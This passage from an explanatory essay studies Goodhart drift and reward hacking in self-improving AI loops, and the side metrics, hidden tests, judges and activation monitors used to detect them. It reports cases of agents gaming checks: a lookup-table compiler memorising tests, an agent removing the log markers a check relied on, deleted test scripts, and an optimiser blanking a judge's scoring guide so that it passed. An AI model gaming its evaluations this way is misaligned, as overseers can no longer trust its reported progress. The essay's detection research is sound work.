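The evidence comes mainly from one run. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, but Srikanth and colleagues tested only agents from the main run on outside benchmarks. They also tried AIDE²'s step-47 agent as the author of further rewrites, running it and the human-built agent three times each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so it remains unclear which is better at improving agents. They say a firm answer would cost too much because each extra run needs its own evaluation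 on outside benchmarks, and they warn that one false acceptance could derail a run.

Weco has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can improve themselves, but it also published *SpecBench*, whose results are unfavourable to such agents. All four *SpecBench* authors worked on AIDE². Independent replication would still add more than another result from Weco.

### Why the findings differ

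The most important difference is probably that AIDE² selects on private grades, while the search procedures in *SpecBench* select on a score that the coding agent sees and tries to raise. Exploiting the visible score therefore helps a version survive in *SpecBench* but not in AIDE². About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on the visible score. Selecting on that score would have favoured them, although some of their private grades were so close to the incumbent's that noise could have caused the rejection.

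The risk of exploitation also depends on what the loop edits. A lookup table can replace a compiler if the only target is one set of compiler tests, but a research agent has to produce new solutions for many tasks. This makes memorising answers less useful in AIDE², even without a private grade. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Darwin Gödel Machine also edits a general-purpose agent and still produced an exploit. In that case, the agent controlled the log that the check relied on, and the target covered one narrow fault on three tasks.

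The rules for keeping changes may also affect how long tampering lasts. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every agent that can still edit code, so an edit that brings no benefit can survive and pass to later agents. AIDE² kept only seven rewrites, which gave unhelpful edits fewer chances to persist. A strict rule can still let tampering through if the same rewrite contains a real improvement. Wang and colleagues did not audit AIDE².

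Some of the contrast comes from how the studies measured reward hacking. The 73.8% in Weco's earlier study and the 32% for AIDE²'s final agent both concern KernelBench, but the earlier study gave agents 100 steps and AIDE² gave them 20. The earlier study also found that the gap grew with more steps. The studies used different models and definitions, so their rates cannot show how much AIDE²'s design reduced reward hacking. The fall from 55% to 32% is a fairer comparison because the conditions stayed the same, though about a third of the final agent's cases still counted as reward hacking.

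Gains from one loop also don't imply that editing harnesses generally works. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) criticises earlier work for searching and reporting results on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, automatic harness improvement did no better than simple methods that used similar amounts of computation on the tasks themselves, and its gains carried over poorly to held-out tasks. The gains from AIDE² carried over more convincingly. Its agents had equal budgets for each task, but those budgets exclude the eight-day search.

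To test directly whether the private grade caused the decline, one could run AIDE² twice from the same starting agent, using the visible score for the gate in one run and the private score in the other, and then compare reward hacking on KernelBench. Srikanth and colleagues report no such comparison, so the private grade is a likely cause but not an established one.

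## Why a metric nobody optimises can reveal drift

The hidden tests in *SpecBench* exposed the lookup-table compiler because it stored answers only to the visible tests. A metric outside the loop can expose other kinds of drift for the same reason. Selecting for high scores on the target metric partly selects for errors that inflate those scores, and a separate metric may not share those errors.

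*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) gives the example of an editor who compares internship applicants' vocabularies by testing them on 40 words, a tiny sample of the words they know. If someone teaches every applicant those 40 words just before the test, scores rise while vocabularies hardly change, even though there was nothing wrong with the words. Suppose an applicant already knew about half the words of this difficulty. After the lesson, the applicant would score 40 on the original list but only about 20 on a second list of 40 new words. If half of the second list came from the original, the applicant would score about 30 on it, and the second test would miss half of the inflation.

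### Two metrics with different errors

Write the target metric as M = G + A and the side metric as S = G + B, where G is the goal and A and B are errors. Nobody can calculate Goodhart drift, (Mₜ − M₀) − (Gₜ − G₀), directly, because G is unknown. Putting S in place of G gives

(Mₜ − M₀) − (Sₜ − S₀) = drift − (Bₜ − B₀)

A constant error in S cancels out, so the side metric can read too high or too low by the same amount in every round. On average, the gap between the two metrics' gains equals the drift if selection leaves the average of B unchanged.

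If B is unrelated to the goal, selection on M shifts B only when B is correlated with A. Take the best of 100 candidates from the earlier calculation, where true effects had variance 1 and the target's errors had variance 4. The winner's measured effect of 5.6 consisted of about 1.1 of true effect and 4.5 of error. If the side metric's errors also have variance 4, and their correlation with the target's errors is ρ, the winner's average side error is

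E[B | M = 5.6] = 5.6 × 4ρ / (1 + 4) ≈ 4.5ρ

The winner's average readings are then:

| Correlation of errors | Target metric | Side metric | True effect | Gap between metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.6 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0 |

The side metric gives the true effect on average if its errors are independent of the target's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it gives three times the true effect, and the gap between the two metrics shows only half of the drift. Larger errors in the side metric hide more of the drift, and if their standard deviation were twice that of the target's errors, the same correlation would hide all of it.

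Scoring the winner again on the target metric works like a weak side metric. Suppose half the variance of A is noise that changes with each run, and half is fixed, such as an edit's accidental fit to the validation text. The errors in the two runs then have a correlation of 0.5, so the second score averages 3.4 and the fixed part of the error stays hidden. Scoring on a different text could reveal it, because the edit's accidental fit to that text would be different.

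Drift becomes easier to see as it builds up over rounds. In the earlier example, ten accepted edits appeared to gain about 15 but really lost about 5. A side metric with independent errors would, on average, show that loss. Measuring the loss requires comparing only the first and last versions, so the result has the noise of one comparison, with a standard deviation of 2 if the side metric is as noisy as the target.

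### Conditions for detecting drift

The side metric has to track the goal or an attribute that the loop is likely to sacrifice. Even if its errors are independent, a metric that hardly responds to quality won't reveal drift. Memory use, for instance, would not have revealed that Dan Woods's compressed model could no longer call tools. A drop in a metric for one sacrificed attribute can warn of drift, but it measures only the loss of that attribute.

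The auxiliary metric's errors also have to differ from the target metric's, and a new name or a new set of questions does not guarantee that. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed the log markers, a second check that relied on them would have failed along with the first. Two language models that both overrate long answers would also make poor checks on each other.

Sensitivity matters because the losses in each round may be small. If a model gets half the questions right on a side benchmark of 100, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 20 edits in the earlier example, each of which reduces accuracy by half a per cent, would lower the score from 50% to about 45%, a loss no larger than the standard error. With 2,500 questions, the standard error would be 1 point.

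Finally, the loop must not have adapted to the side metric. If the hidden compiler tests in *SpecBench* had leaked to the agent, the lookup table could have stored their answers as well. People can also turn a side metric into a target, though more slowly, by acting on it.

### What a fall or a steady reading means

A fall in a side metric may be noise. For the best of 100 candidates with independent errors, a single side reading is negative about 30% of the time, although the true effect is negative only about 10% of the time. The side metric can also fall on average while true quality improves. This happens when the errors have a correlation of −0.5, as they might if edits that suit one text tend to suit another less well.

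A side metric sometimes falls because of a worthwhile trade-off. Koretz notes that if pupils do poorly on basic equations, teachers *should* spend more time on them, which leaves less for other topics. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the neglected topics matter, which the side metric does not measure.

A steady side metric does not prove safety either. If it tracks the goal well and the target keeps rising, a flat reading means the apparent improvement is false. Two equal readings can also miss a rise and fall between them. In the earlier two-attribute example, the sum of the two skills is 11.8 at the start and again near the end, so anyone who compared only those readings would miss the peak of 14.1. The metric may also be unable to move, as when a model already answers every question correctly, or the loss may be in something it does not cover.

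### State tests and audit tests in American schools

American schools provide a long-running test of the idea. States reward or penalise schools according to pupils' scores on a state test, so teachers and officials try to raise those scores. Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise more than learning does. They usually look for it with an audit test, which measures similar skills but whose results have little or no effect on the schools.

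The most common audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, explain that NAEP suits this purpose because it is broad and schools rarely prepare for it. The score on the state's own test corresponds to the target metric, and the NAEP score to the side metric.

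In the 1990s, Kentucky used a test called KIRIS to reward and penalise schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined whether the test's large score gains reflected real learning. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but slipped slightly on NAEP. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

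Koretz and Barron also looked for inflation within KIRIS, which reused some of its questions. If pupils had learned the old questions rather than the subject, those in the schools with the largest gains should have found new questions unusually hard. Koretz and Béguin report a modest pattern of this kind in three of four comparisons in maths, but not in reading. The check probably underestimated inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones, so preparing for the old ones would have helped with both.

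*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared results on the state's TAAS test with results on NAEP. From 1994 to 1998, average fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the group of pupils, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

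Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, though TAAS scores rose even more. In eighth-grade maths, the NAEP gain was only slightly above the national one, while TAAS scores rose sharply. The gap between white and black pupils narrowed substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP.

Klein and colleagues also gave three outside tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS. The outside tests covered maths and science. The correlations were as follows:

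| Tests compared | Across pupils | Across school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside tests | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| A TAAS test and an outside test | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging scores over a school removes much of the luck of individual pupils, so correlations between tests normally rise. They did rise between the outside tests, but the correlations between TAAS and the outside tests almost vanished. One explanation is that some schools prepared pupils for TAAS more than others did, which would add an error shared by the whole school that averaging cannot remove. The same preparation could have raised a school's TAAS maths and reading scores together. If so, the errors of the two TAAS tests were correlated, and neither would have been a good side metric for the other.

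This evidence is weaker than the statewide comparison. Klein and colleagues did not choose the 20 schools to represent Texas, and with so few schools, a true correlation of about 0.4 could easily appear as zero. Even 0.4 would be well below the correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between the outside tests.

### Other explanations for the gaps

The state test and NAEP do not measure exactly the same skills. If a state's teachers get better at teaching the state's curriculum, scores should rise more on the state test than on NAEP. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, conclude that a simple comparison of two tests is useful only when the disparity is very large.

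The disparity in Texas was large. For differences in content to explain all of it, only about 30 to 40% of the real progress in fourth-grade reading could have shown up on a national reading test. That is possible, but hard to believe for a skill as general as reading.

Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP because the result does not affect them. This lowers NAEP scores, but it distorts the gains only if effort changes over time. In general, a constant difference between two metrics does not affect a comparison of their gains.

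Changes in who takes the test are a more serious problem. Excluded pupils made up 3.9% of Kentucky's fourth-grade reading sample in 1994 and 8.9% in 1998, according to an analysis by Wise. If the additional 5% would have scored 40 points below average, excluding them raised the average by about 2 points, a third of the reported gain of 5.9. Wise used the excluded pupils' KIRIS scores to estimate the effect. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports the conclusion that the gain was as large as first announced. A side metric can therefore drift for reasons specific to it, and the target may help to check it.

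In Texas, such changes would make the disparity harder to explain. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that the state excluded more pupils with disabilities over time and that more pupils repeated a year or dropped out, which would have exaggerated the NAEP gains. Some pupils had also reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would have reduced the measured TAAS gains and made the gap between white and black pupils look smaller. This ceiling effect may explain part of the disagreement about inequality.

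*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that lax test security causes score inflation, whether the stakes are high or low. This disputes the cause of inflation, not its existence. The comparison with NAEP cannot rule out lax security in Texas, where teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils. In the two-error model, the gap estimates the size of A but does not identify its source.

Another RAND study, by Grissmer and colleagues, appeared to contradict the Texas findings. It found that Texas pupils did better on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere and suggested that the state's accountability system might be a reason. But high NAEP scores are compatible with inflated TAAS gains, because a state can have good schools and still overstate how fast they are improving. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reviews the conflict between the two studies.

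### How much one audit can detect

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) analysed 628 pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP across many states between 2009 and 2024, allowing for chance and leaving out the change across the pandemic. State test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. In Texas reading, the gap grew roughly two to three times as fast, by about 0.18 to 0.34 standard deviations over four years. The multi-state average could reflect either score inflation or better coverage of state curricula, and reardon and colleagues do not choose between them.

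Hundreds of NAEP comparisons can establish the average gap, but a single state's results would often miss a gap of this size. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, and less than half of the variation in its measured two-year changes reflects real differences between states. Since 2015, the typical error in one such change has been 0.047 standard deviations, the same as the average gap over that period.

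The inflated scores are still informative. After correcting state-test changes for the average gap and pulling them towards the average change, reardon and colleagues could estimate a state's true NAEP change with a typical error of 0.033, smaller than the error in NAEP's own measurement. Using both tests reduced the typical error to 0.027. A drifting target can remain useful if its usual drift is known, though the correction would fail in a state whose drift suddenly became much worse.

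### Audit questions inside the test

Separate audit tests are scarce, and pupils may not take them seriously. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose placing audit questions inside the high-stakes test. Some would cover important material that the test usually omits, and others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For example, one preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise common side ratios of right-angled triangles, such as 3:4:5, because answers were usually whole numbers. A question about a triangle with short sides of 4 and 6 would show whether a pupil understood Pythagoras' theorem. If pupils improved much more on the usual questions than on the audit questions, that would suggest score inflation.

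Audit questions can be added in a test's first year or later, and both choices have drawbacks. Including them from the first year gives a baseline from before any coaching, but the designers do not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have time to notice the audit questions. Adding them later lets the designers target patterns that preparation books already teach, but leaves no baseline. Researchers can still compare schools without one, for instance by checking whether audit questions are unusually hard for pupils in schools with rapid gains. Koretz and Béguin's other designs rotate several sets of audit questions, combine early and late sets, or also test pupils in a place where the stakes are low.

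A missing baseline is hard to reconstruct because score inflation can distort the scale. Testing agencies reuse some questions to make scores comparable between years. If coaching has made those questions easier, the standard calculation counts the improvement as higher ability and raises everyone's score. New audit questions placed on that scale will then appear harder than they are. Recording the side metric before a self-optimising loop makes its first edit avoids this problem.

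Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried audit questions on maths tests in three grades. The difference in performance between usual and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had narrowly missed the proficiency mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation. Several other comparisons found nothing, so the method is promising but not yet reliable.

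There is also little incentive to use audit questions, since they can leave reported gains unchanged or reduce them, and everyone in the system benefits from larger gains. Koretz and Béguin suggest that an independent body may have to run the audits. Nonpartisan Education Review, a critic of Koretz's work, quotes a 2020 post in which Koretz acknowledged that such redesigns "have not affected practice".

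## The side metrics in use and what they have detected

People who run a self-optimising loop usually have to choose or build their own side metrics. Most of these belong to one of eight kinds:

| Kind | What it measures | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Success on tasks kept away from the loop | Memorised answers and overfitting | Faults that the hidden tasks do not test either |
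| Longer or costlier re-tests | Success with more cases, more time or longer outputs | Gains that exist only on the cheap test | Damage beyond the larger budget |
| Behaviour measures | Length, diversity, distance from the starting model | Changes in how the system behaves | Whether a change does harm |
| Rule checks | Whether outputs and files obey fixed rules | Violations that someone anticipated | Anything without a rule |
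| A second judge | Another model's verdict on an output or a record of work | Exploits that are visible in the text | Errors that it shares with the first judge |
| Activation readings | Patterns in the model's internal numbers | Behaviour that the monitor has learned to recognise | Unfamiliar behaviour |
| Human spot checks | A person's judgement of a sample | Faults that nobody anticipated | Rare faults and plausible errors |
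| Unpassable test cases | Whether the system passes a test that honest work cannot pass | Leaked answers and tampering with tests | Exploits that leave the case failed |

Some of the systems below used these measurements to block or stop changes, so the measurements were part of the gate. What they detected is still informative, because a loop could log the same measurements without acting on them.

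### Hidden tasks and fuller re-tests

Hidden tests exposed the lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench*, but they do not work equally well in every setting. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. It hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and counted a solution as suspect if it passed every visible test but failed a hidden one.

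On the 145 problems with sound tests, three commercial agents wrote a total of nine suspect solutions. Human reviewers classed two as reward hacking, three as shortcuts that work only for some inputs, and four as honest attempts that had each failed a single hidden test. Three other shortcuts passed all the hidden tests. Because the hidden tests were a random sample of the existing ones, anything the test writers had overlooked was missing from both the visible and hidden tests. The combined tests in *SpecBench* are better at finding such gaps.

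A hidden set also has to be large enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts and assessing code. Of the 100 cases in the largest set, the loop used 81 and held out 19. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases and 10.5 points on the 19. Wahi considers such a close match unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set could move the result by one case. The smaller sets held out four to eight cases at most, so each case was worth 12 to 25 points.

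A fuller re-test repeats the target's own measurement on more cases or with a larger budget. One of Wahi's loops tuned an AI judge of code quality until its scores matched the reference scores for 12 of 15 software directories (80%). On the full set of 54, only 28 matched (51.9%). If the same 12 matched both times, the judge agreed with the reference on only 16 of the other 39. The reference scores may explain part of the drop, since senior engineers scored 15 directories and a model scored the rest.

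Re-tests use a lot of computation because evaluation accounts for most of what a loop uses. In Wahi's 100-case run, evaluation took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, drafting the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000. Repeating the full evaluation every round would nearly double token use, so it makes more sense to re-test incumbents only occasionally.

### Length, diversity and distance

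Behaviour measures are easy to collect because they need no correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes five signals that give almost all the early warning of a failed run, including entropy (how varied the model's choices of next token are), the spread of rewards, and the KL divergence from the starting model. According to the guide, most failed runs show trouble on such measures 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

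The spread of rewards matters because many training methods compare several answers to the same question. If every answer earns the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from. The majority-vote model that collapsed into stock answers would probably have triggered this warning. But the guide's warnings concern runs in which the reward eventually falls, whereas under Goodhart drift the reward may keep rising.

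Distance from the starting model is a poor measure of harm. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a policy that moved far from its starting point and still performed well, because its reward model did not overrate unfamiliar answers. In *Better Call Reward*, by contrast, a legal model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training, while its logged KL divergence from the starting model (probably an average per token) was still below 0.01.

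Length is more useful when designers already suspect that the target rewards it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that checks on length or formatting can diagnose known weaknesses, but argues that adding a new check for each exploit is unsustainable. It also describes a more general measure, the Cluster Separation Index, which flags outputs whose internal representations are extreme outliers. An outlier is only a reason to investigate, since a new and better solution could also be unusual.

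### SAHOO's Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four behaviour measures into one number. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, truthfulness and school maths. After each answer, the system scored it, wrote feedback into a new prompt and asked for a better answer, for up to 20 rounds. The Goal Drift Index (GDI) compares the current answer with the first one:

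GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

- The semantic part is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity between the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). It is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles.
- The lexical part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers' word frequencies. It runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common.
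- The structural part is the average proportional change in features such as length, number of lines and use of code blocks. Each change counts as at most 1.
- The distributional part is the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of the baseline answers and those of recent ones. This is the least total movement that would turn one collection of points into the other.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced experts' labels of which answers had drifted, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. The labels covered 54 answers from 18 tasks, although the paper elsewhere gives the number of tasks as six.

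Suppose that an answer to a maths problem grows from 100 words on five lines to 150 words on ten. If these are the only structural features, they have changed by 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.75. With a cosine similarity of 0.8 and made-up values for the lexical and distributional parts, the index is:

| Part | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Lexical | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
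| Structural | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.158 |
| Distributional | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.058 |
| GDI | | | 0.29 |

This is below the threshold. The semantic part has the largest weight but contributes little here because its value is small. Sahoo and colleagues call semantic drift the dominant contributor because of its weight, but establishing that would also require the typical values of all four parts.

The index measures change, harmful or not. It would still be 0.29 if the answer had grown because the model corrected a mistake. If the model instead changed only one digit of a correct result, the index would stay close to 0. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first answer already has a fault, the index measures movement away from that fault.

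The second measure in *SAHOO*, regression risk, estimates the chance that the next quality score will fall more than δ below the best so far:

R ≈ Φ((Q_max − δ − Q̂) / σ)

Here Q_max is the best score, Q̂ is the next score predicted by a straight line through the past scores, σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the line slopes downwards steeply enough, the formula adds an amount proportional to the slope, capping the total at 1.

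If the scores so far are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the prediction is 0.9 and σ is 0.129. With δ = 0.05, the risk is Φ(−0.15/0.129), or about 12%. The scores have never fallen, and the risk is this high only because σ counts steady improvement as volatility. A more important limitation is that Q is the target metric. Q keeps rising under Goodhart drift, so this risk can stay low while performance on the actual goal gets worse.

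### What the results on 189 tasks support

The main results were as follows:

| | Programming | Truthfulness | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.689 → 0.805 |
| Average GDI | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
| Rules obeyed | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Rule violations | 0 | 170 | 0 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications, and most of the others were overconfident claims. The averages for all three kinds of task stayed below 0.44, but the standard deviation across individual tasks was about 0.12. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about one task in five was above the threshold.

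Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same loop without monitoring, so their results do not show that monitoring prevented drift. They call the comparison with an unmonitored loop implicit and say that such a loop would probably have drifted more. The loop could stop when the index crossed its threshold, and feedback based on the drift analysis and the rule violations went into the next prompt, so the index and the rule checks were not side metrics.

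The set-up is also a mild form of self-improvement. The model's weights never changed, and each task had its own series of revised answers, so a loss on one task could not carry over to another.

Several of the paper's figures conflict. It reports that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning that their scores settled, but gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. Elsewhere it reports that 72.5% did not converge. It also reports 3,780 rounds in total, exactly 20 for each task, even though tasks were supposed to stop once they converged.

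*SAHOO* defines efficiency as the gain in quality divided by the GDI. Dividing the average gain by the average GDI gives 0.38 for programming and 0.07 for truthfulness, but the paper reports 0.67 and 0.60. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but a difference this large needs an explanation. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the paper is more useful as a design for a monitor than as evidence that the monitor works.

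### Comparing the target with the true reward

*Better Call Reward* measures drift more directly by comparing the target metric with the true reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a target metric that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. They logged the true reward but did not use it in training.

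On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving a final answer. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so the limit may have cut it off. Alternatively, the model may have learned not to give a final answer. A re-test with a larger limit would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers left this for future work.

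They calculated the Goodhart Divergence Metric, the moving correlation between target and true reward, over 128 values at a time. Their second measure of drift, the regret gap, compares the gains in the target M and the true reward G:

(Mₜ − M₀) − α(Gₜ − G₀), where α = Cov(M, G) / Var(G)

with M and G smoothed over time and α estimated from the first tenth of training. This is the formula for Goodhart drift with a factor α that converts the true reward into the target's units. At the end of training, the correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097, so the target had gained about 1.1 units more than the change in true reward could account for.

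The correlation and the estimate of α both suggest a bad target, but neither measures the damage well. The correlation stayed near zero for most of training, which suggests the target was poor from the start but doesn't show when training went wrong. The estimate of α assumes that the target and the true reward move together in the first tenth of training, but accuracy fell from 50% to 33% during that period.

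The definition of the true reward also hides much of the harm. Before training, the model was right on 50% of test questions and wrong on 40%, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, which lowered the average to 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points but the true reward fell by less than 0.07, so most of the regret gap probably comes from the rise in the target. Logging the share of questions answered would have shown the problem much more clearly.

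Both measures need the true reward, which was available here because every question had a known answer. Designers who know the answers to all their training questions can usually train on correctness instead, so these measures are more useful on a small labelled set that the loop does not train on.

The researchers also designed a side metric, the Confidence Theater Score, to measure how lawyerly a response looked. It used the same three features as the target, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum of 1, whether or not it was correct.

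### Rule checks

A rule check gives the same result every time and takes almost no computation, but it catches only what its rule describes. In *Better Call Reward*, a citation check accepted a case name if each party's name had at least three characters. All 12 case names found in a sample of the trained model's responses passed. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Only a search of a case database could show which citations were real.

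A violation can also be harmless. *EvilGenie* flagged any change to the test files, and Google's Gemini CLI deleted the testing script in several runs. Its solutions in those runs were correct, and Gabor and colleagues think it deleted the script as cleanup.

Wahi reports 13 automatic rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. Six of these reversed edits that had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three others blocked edits that told the agent to read files or run commands. Two more blocked edits that added too many examples, although the optimiser's instructions allowed three and the check allowed only one. Rules about the text of an edit cannot predict its effect. The edit that lowered the pass rate to 33.3% had passed every check on its wording, and a language model had approved it.

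### A second judge

A second language model can check an output, or the full record of how an agent produced it, for reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models as detectors on 5,021 labelled records. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random case of reward hacking a higher suspicion score than a random honest record. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best model with full results scored 0.962, while the weakest scored 0.817 and flagged 35% of honest records.

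Detection was worse on records of agents using tools over many turns, the kind that self-improving agents produce. The four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on these records, and the share of reward hacking they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differed in length, subject and labelling, so the number of turns may not be the cause.

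*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found a similar difference using tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A solution can pass these tests only by breaking the instructions, so every pass is known to be cheating. Language models caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42 to 65% on larger software projects.

In *EvilGenie*, a GPT-5 judge detected exploits better than the hidden tests did. On the problems with sound tests, it missed no known exploit and raised one false alarm. But human reviewers examined only 27 problems, mostly ones that an automatic method had already flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would not count as an error.

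One of Wahi's judges gave four out of five to a software library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. It praised this error handling as defensive. A second judge with the same tendency would probably give the library a similar score.

Small changes to a judge can also look like drift in the system it judges. When Wahi asked a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring rather than after, its agreement with the reference scores rose from 23 of 54 directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). In *RH-Detect*, removing the agent's reasoning from the record raised one small judge's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered another's from 0.977 to 0.950. Researchers should therefore keep the judge's model, prompt and input the same throughout a run, or rescore the old versions after any change.

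### Readings of internal activations

A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. The difficulty in a self-optimising loop is that the behaviour to detect may not exist yet when someone builds the monitor. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor on an early version of a model and used it on a later one. Their method, Representational Effective Theory (RET), works in four steps:

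1. Another language model wrote about 1,000 examples of reasoning and code for programming problems. About half used one of three known exploits, a quarter considered an exploit but rejected it, and a quarter solved the problem without mentioning one.
2. The early model, GPT-OSS-20B, read these examples while the researchers recorded its activations at one layer.
3. A small network learned to compress the activations up to each token into 128 numbers from which it could predict the next 128. The first of these numbers also learned to indicate whether the text was committing to an exploit.
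4. The researchers froze this network and applied it to a version of the model that had gone through 360 further steps of reinforcement learning.

The further training made reward hacking common. The early model used an exploit in 5 of 1,995 responses, while simple pattern checks flagged 970 responses from the later model. The monitor distinguished exploit-related tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. On 553 responses from the later model, it flagged every response that used an exploit and 14 that did not. Ten of those 14 contained exploit-related reasoning. In one, the model decided to cheat but stopped before writing any code.

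This is good evidence that a monitor can work on behaviour that was almost absent from the model it was built on. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew what to look for, because the training examples covered the same three exploits that the later model used, and the people who designed the instructions for writing those examples had already read some of the later model's responses. The alarm rule, at least 20 tokens with a score above 0.7, was exploratory, and the test covered one small update with one random seed. Pattern checks on the final code could already find these exploits, so the monitor would be most useful for exploits that leave no such pattern, but the experiment did not test any of those.

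Other activation monitors have been less reliable after model updates. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained simple monitors to recognise properties of a prompt, such as harmful requests or personal information, then updated the models and left the monitors unchanged. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. About 14% of the monitors had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Compressing the weights to fewer bits, as Dan Woods did, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only about 1 to 3% of cases.

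The results also varied with what the monitor was built to detect. Across all updates, 57% of the monitors for personal information had a large fall, compared with 8% of those for prompts that a model should refuse. Most of the information the monitors relied on was still in the activations, but in a different form. Adjusting the new activations to match the old ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 outdated monitors on which Duan tested repairs.

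Duan's monitors read the activations at the end of a prompt, whereas RET follows them throughout a response, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Together they suggest keeping a set of labelled examples and running it through each new incumbent to check that the monitor still works. If the monitor no longer flags the known exploits, a lack of flags on new outputs is little evidence that they are free of exploits. Activation monitors are usually impossible in loops that use a model through a company's API, because the API does not provide the activations.

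### Human spot checks

People can notice faults that automatic checks don't cover. In an early version of one of Wahi's loops, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without scores, and the evaluation program filled in three out of five each time. A constant three was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the edit. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this, but also counts the incident among the 13 automatic rejections.

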